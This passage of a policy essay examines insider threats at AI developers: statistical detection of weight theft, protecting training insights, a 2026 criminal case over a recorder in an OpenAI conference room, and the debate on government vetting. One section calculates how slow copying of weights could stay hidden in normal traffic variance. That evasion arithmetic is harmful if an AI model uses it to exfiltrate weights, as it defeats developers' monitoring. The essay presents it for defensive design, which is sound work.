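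Some US officials see nationality as a good guide to risk. Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Officials also discussed barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The government has lifted its controls on Anthropic's two models, but it could impose the same restriction on the next model from any company.

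### Counting copies and approving acts

Nuclear accounting can't show that someone has copied the weights, so a developer has to measure what leaves the building instead. Someone who copies the weights slowly could still go unnoticed. Suppose the machines that run a model send out 4 terabytes of data on an average day, and the total typically varies by 200 gigabytes. An engineer who copies 20 gigabytes a day would take 100 days to copy a 2-terabyte set of weights, adding 2,000 gigabytes to the traffic. If the daily variation is independent, the 100-day total typically varies by 200 × √100, which is also 2,000 gigabytes, so the theft would be hard to distinguish from a few months of slightly higher use.

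The theft of 4 grams of uranium a week was easier to detect after four inventories, at about three standard errors. The developer could detect theft more easily than the uranium plant by making its traffic more predictable. If daily traffic varied by 20 gigabytes instead of 200, the stolen weights would amount to ten standard errors.

Other parts of the nuclear system carry over more easily, such as separating custody from record-keeping and redesigning jobs to need less access. But recovering a stolen file doesn't end the danger the way recovering stolen uranium might, because the thief may have made another copy.

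Banks have one person enter a payment and another approve it. This suits single, deliberate acts, and an AI developer performs many of them, such as sending the weights to a new data centre, replacing the model that customers use, or giving someone permission to copy a checkpoint. Each has a clear beginning and leaves a record, so a second person can check it before it happens.

Research has too few moments when someone could practically approve access in advance. If 500 researchers each opened 40 code files a day, approving every one would take 20,000 decisions a day. Colleagues also explain ideas to each other over lunch, and nobody could approve those conversations in advance. Clearances are a closer comparison for research because they were designed for secrets that people carry in their heads.

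### Ideas that fit in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (July 2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to train a model or to run it cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements.

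A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately. A thief who steals a training method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but can use the method to build one model after another. A small criminal gang might therefore prefer the weights, while a foreign developer with its own data centres might prefer the method.

Insights are harder to keep in one place, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at a May 2025 RAND workshop in San Francisco said that even the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

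This makes the group of potential insiders much larger. At the invented company, 40 people can copy the weights and another 460 might read the code that trains the model, for a total of 500. An executive's assistant might also hear the important parts in a meeting, and a cleaner might see them on a whiteboard. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, according to Mint's article.

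Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, six of them specific to insights rather than weights. The six include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The workshop's experts worried most about methods that work through people. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, badly configured systems and exposed passwords.

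Internal AI tools can widen access too. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might answer a question with details from a project the person asking isn't supposed to see.

The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that fewer people know all of it. This is the need-to-know principle, and it hinders research in a field where people get ideas by hearing about each other's work. RAND's report uses five levels of protection for insights, matching its earlier levels for weights. The third level adds formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme. The top two could require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, perhaps with government help.

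A developer can choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its insights. This would often be reasonable, because it is much easier to strictly vet the 40 people who can copy the weights than everyone who knows something useful. RAND's report leaves each company to decide which insights deserve protection. Defence agencies mark their secret documents, but an AI researcher may not realise that a technique she has found is worth stealing.

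### The recorder behind the television

A list of insiders based on access to model weights could miss other people who might learn secrets, as a criminal case shows. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and should go on trial in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

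The complaint alleges that on 30 September OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television, in a conference room where executives held meetings and briefed government officials. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to use the room. They allege that a camera later recorded him checking behind the television, and that staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

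Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged his client under a recording law, not as a foreign agent (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, and the company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

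A judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond in November. His new lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to assume their investigation was over.

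An employee who did what the complaint describes might not be on a register of people who can copy the weights, and certainly wouldn't be on a list of people authorised to use the conference room. To include him, a company would need an access test that covered everyone who could physically get into the room, with or without permission. A better lock might then improve security more than vetting all those people.

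A nationality test might not help either. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but he has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020, so the export rules' usual definition of a foreign person would not cover him. A citizenship test would include him, but perhaps not for much longer, because his lawyers say he should soon become an American citizen (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*).

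### Who could read OpenAI's code

Some former OpenAI employees told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

The repository's complexity may once have protected it. An engineer looking for a training method might have needed weeks to find the right files, but now she can ask an AI agent to search for them. The same permission is therefore more dangerous than it was a few years ago, and a company that reviews only changes in people's access would miss the increase in risk.

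OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, strictly controlled repositories and that its main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. The company has also been tightening security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

If OpenAI is right about the separate repositories, far fewer people could take its best ideas than can read its code, but outsiders can't tell how many fewer. To find out, the company would need to count the people who can open each sensitive repository and those who can find the same ideas in messages, documents or answers from an internal assistant.

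Confidential documents can be valuable even without model weights. In January a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing for China thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology.

### Why some people want government vetting

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work and for the government to share classified warnings with developers. It argues that developers face foreign states too powerful for any one company to handle alone. The paper draws on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and elsewhere.

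The simplest reason to clear at least a few people is so that they can receive classified warnings. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is trying to recruit the engineers who maintain a developer's training cluster, it can normally share the details only with someone who has a clearance. This is a good argument for clearing a few security managers, but it doesn't show that the engineers themselves need clearances. The experts ranked sharing information second among the ten most important priorities, and vetting wasn't on that list.

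The government may also be able to detect recruited staff whom the company can't. According to Mint's article, OpenAI warns employees about a stranger who befriends them at their children's playground and asks about their work. An employer that checks the employee will find nothing wrong with her, but an intelligence agency might already know who the stranger is.

Vetting at hiring would not catch someone whom a spy approached two years later. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that employers traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right about one-time checks. Continuous vetting might not help much either, because a conversation at a playground leaves no record.

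The most persuasive argument comes from two supporters of foreign researchers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel. In the article that Homeland Security Newswire reproduces in part, they propose a public framework for vetting foreign staff according to the risk of their access, with government help for developers, so that those staff can keep working on frontier models. A foreign engineer who passed could test an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of biology, whereas the June letter would have stopped her whatever her record.

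### Delay, exclusion and political pressure

The usual objection from inside the companies is that security slows them down. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure, even from America's greatest adversaries. His description doesn't justify those priorities, but vetting can cause long delays. Investigations for High Tier government posts recently took 82 days on average. A developer that hired 100 people a month and made each wait that long would have about 270 people waiting at any time.

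That number depends on whom the developer vets. If only five of the 100 would have access to the weights or the most valuable insights, about 13 people would be waiting, and they could start on other work. Delay is therefore a strong objection to vetting everyone, but a fairly weak one to vetting only the people with that access.

Copying the clearance system in full would also exclude many foreign researchers, since US clearances normally go only to citizens. At the invented company, that would rule out 300 of the 1,000 staff. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank, Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm". He argues that it shrinks American research, sends talent elsewhere and speeds up China's efforts to develop its own technology. He accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas, so his argument is compatible with vetting foreign staff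 individually.

Individual vetting can still discriminate. Alfozan's lawyers said he had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. An investigator might see that as a warning sign, but someone with parents abroad could simply be visiting them four times a year. Pernik urged people not to make assumptions about his client because he is Saudi. Officials who worry about foreign pressure would answer that a spy would exploit ties abroad. Both points are reasonable, so an employee who fails vetting should be able to see the reasons and appeal to someone independent. Conyers and Northover, who lost their sensitive defence posts, could not get the usual board to review the merits of those decisions.

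Vetting could also give the government influence over private research. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement about military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If the same government decided who could work on the most advanced models, it could delay approvals for a company it was in dispute with. Nobody has shown that it has done this, but staff at such a company would have good reason to worry.

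Under the memorandum, the partnerships are voluntary. This protects a small developer with no government business better than one that depends on Pentagon contracts, because the contractor may find it awkward to refuse. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and clear. The same conditions would suit vetting. The government could tell the company what it knows about a person and let the company decide on access, much as the FBI supplies criminal records to nuclear plants, which then decide whom to admit.
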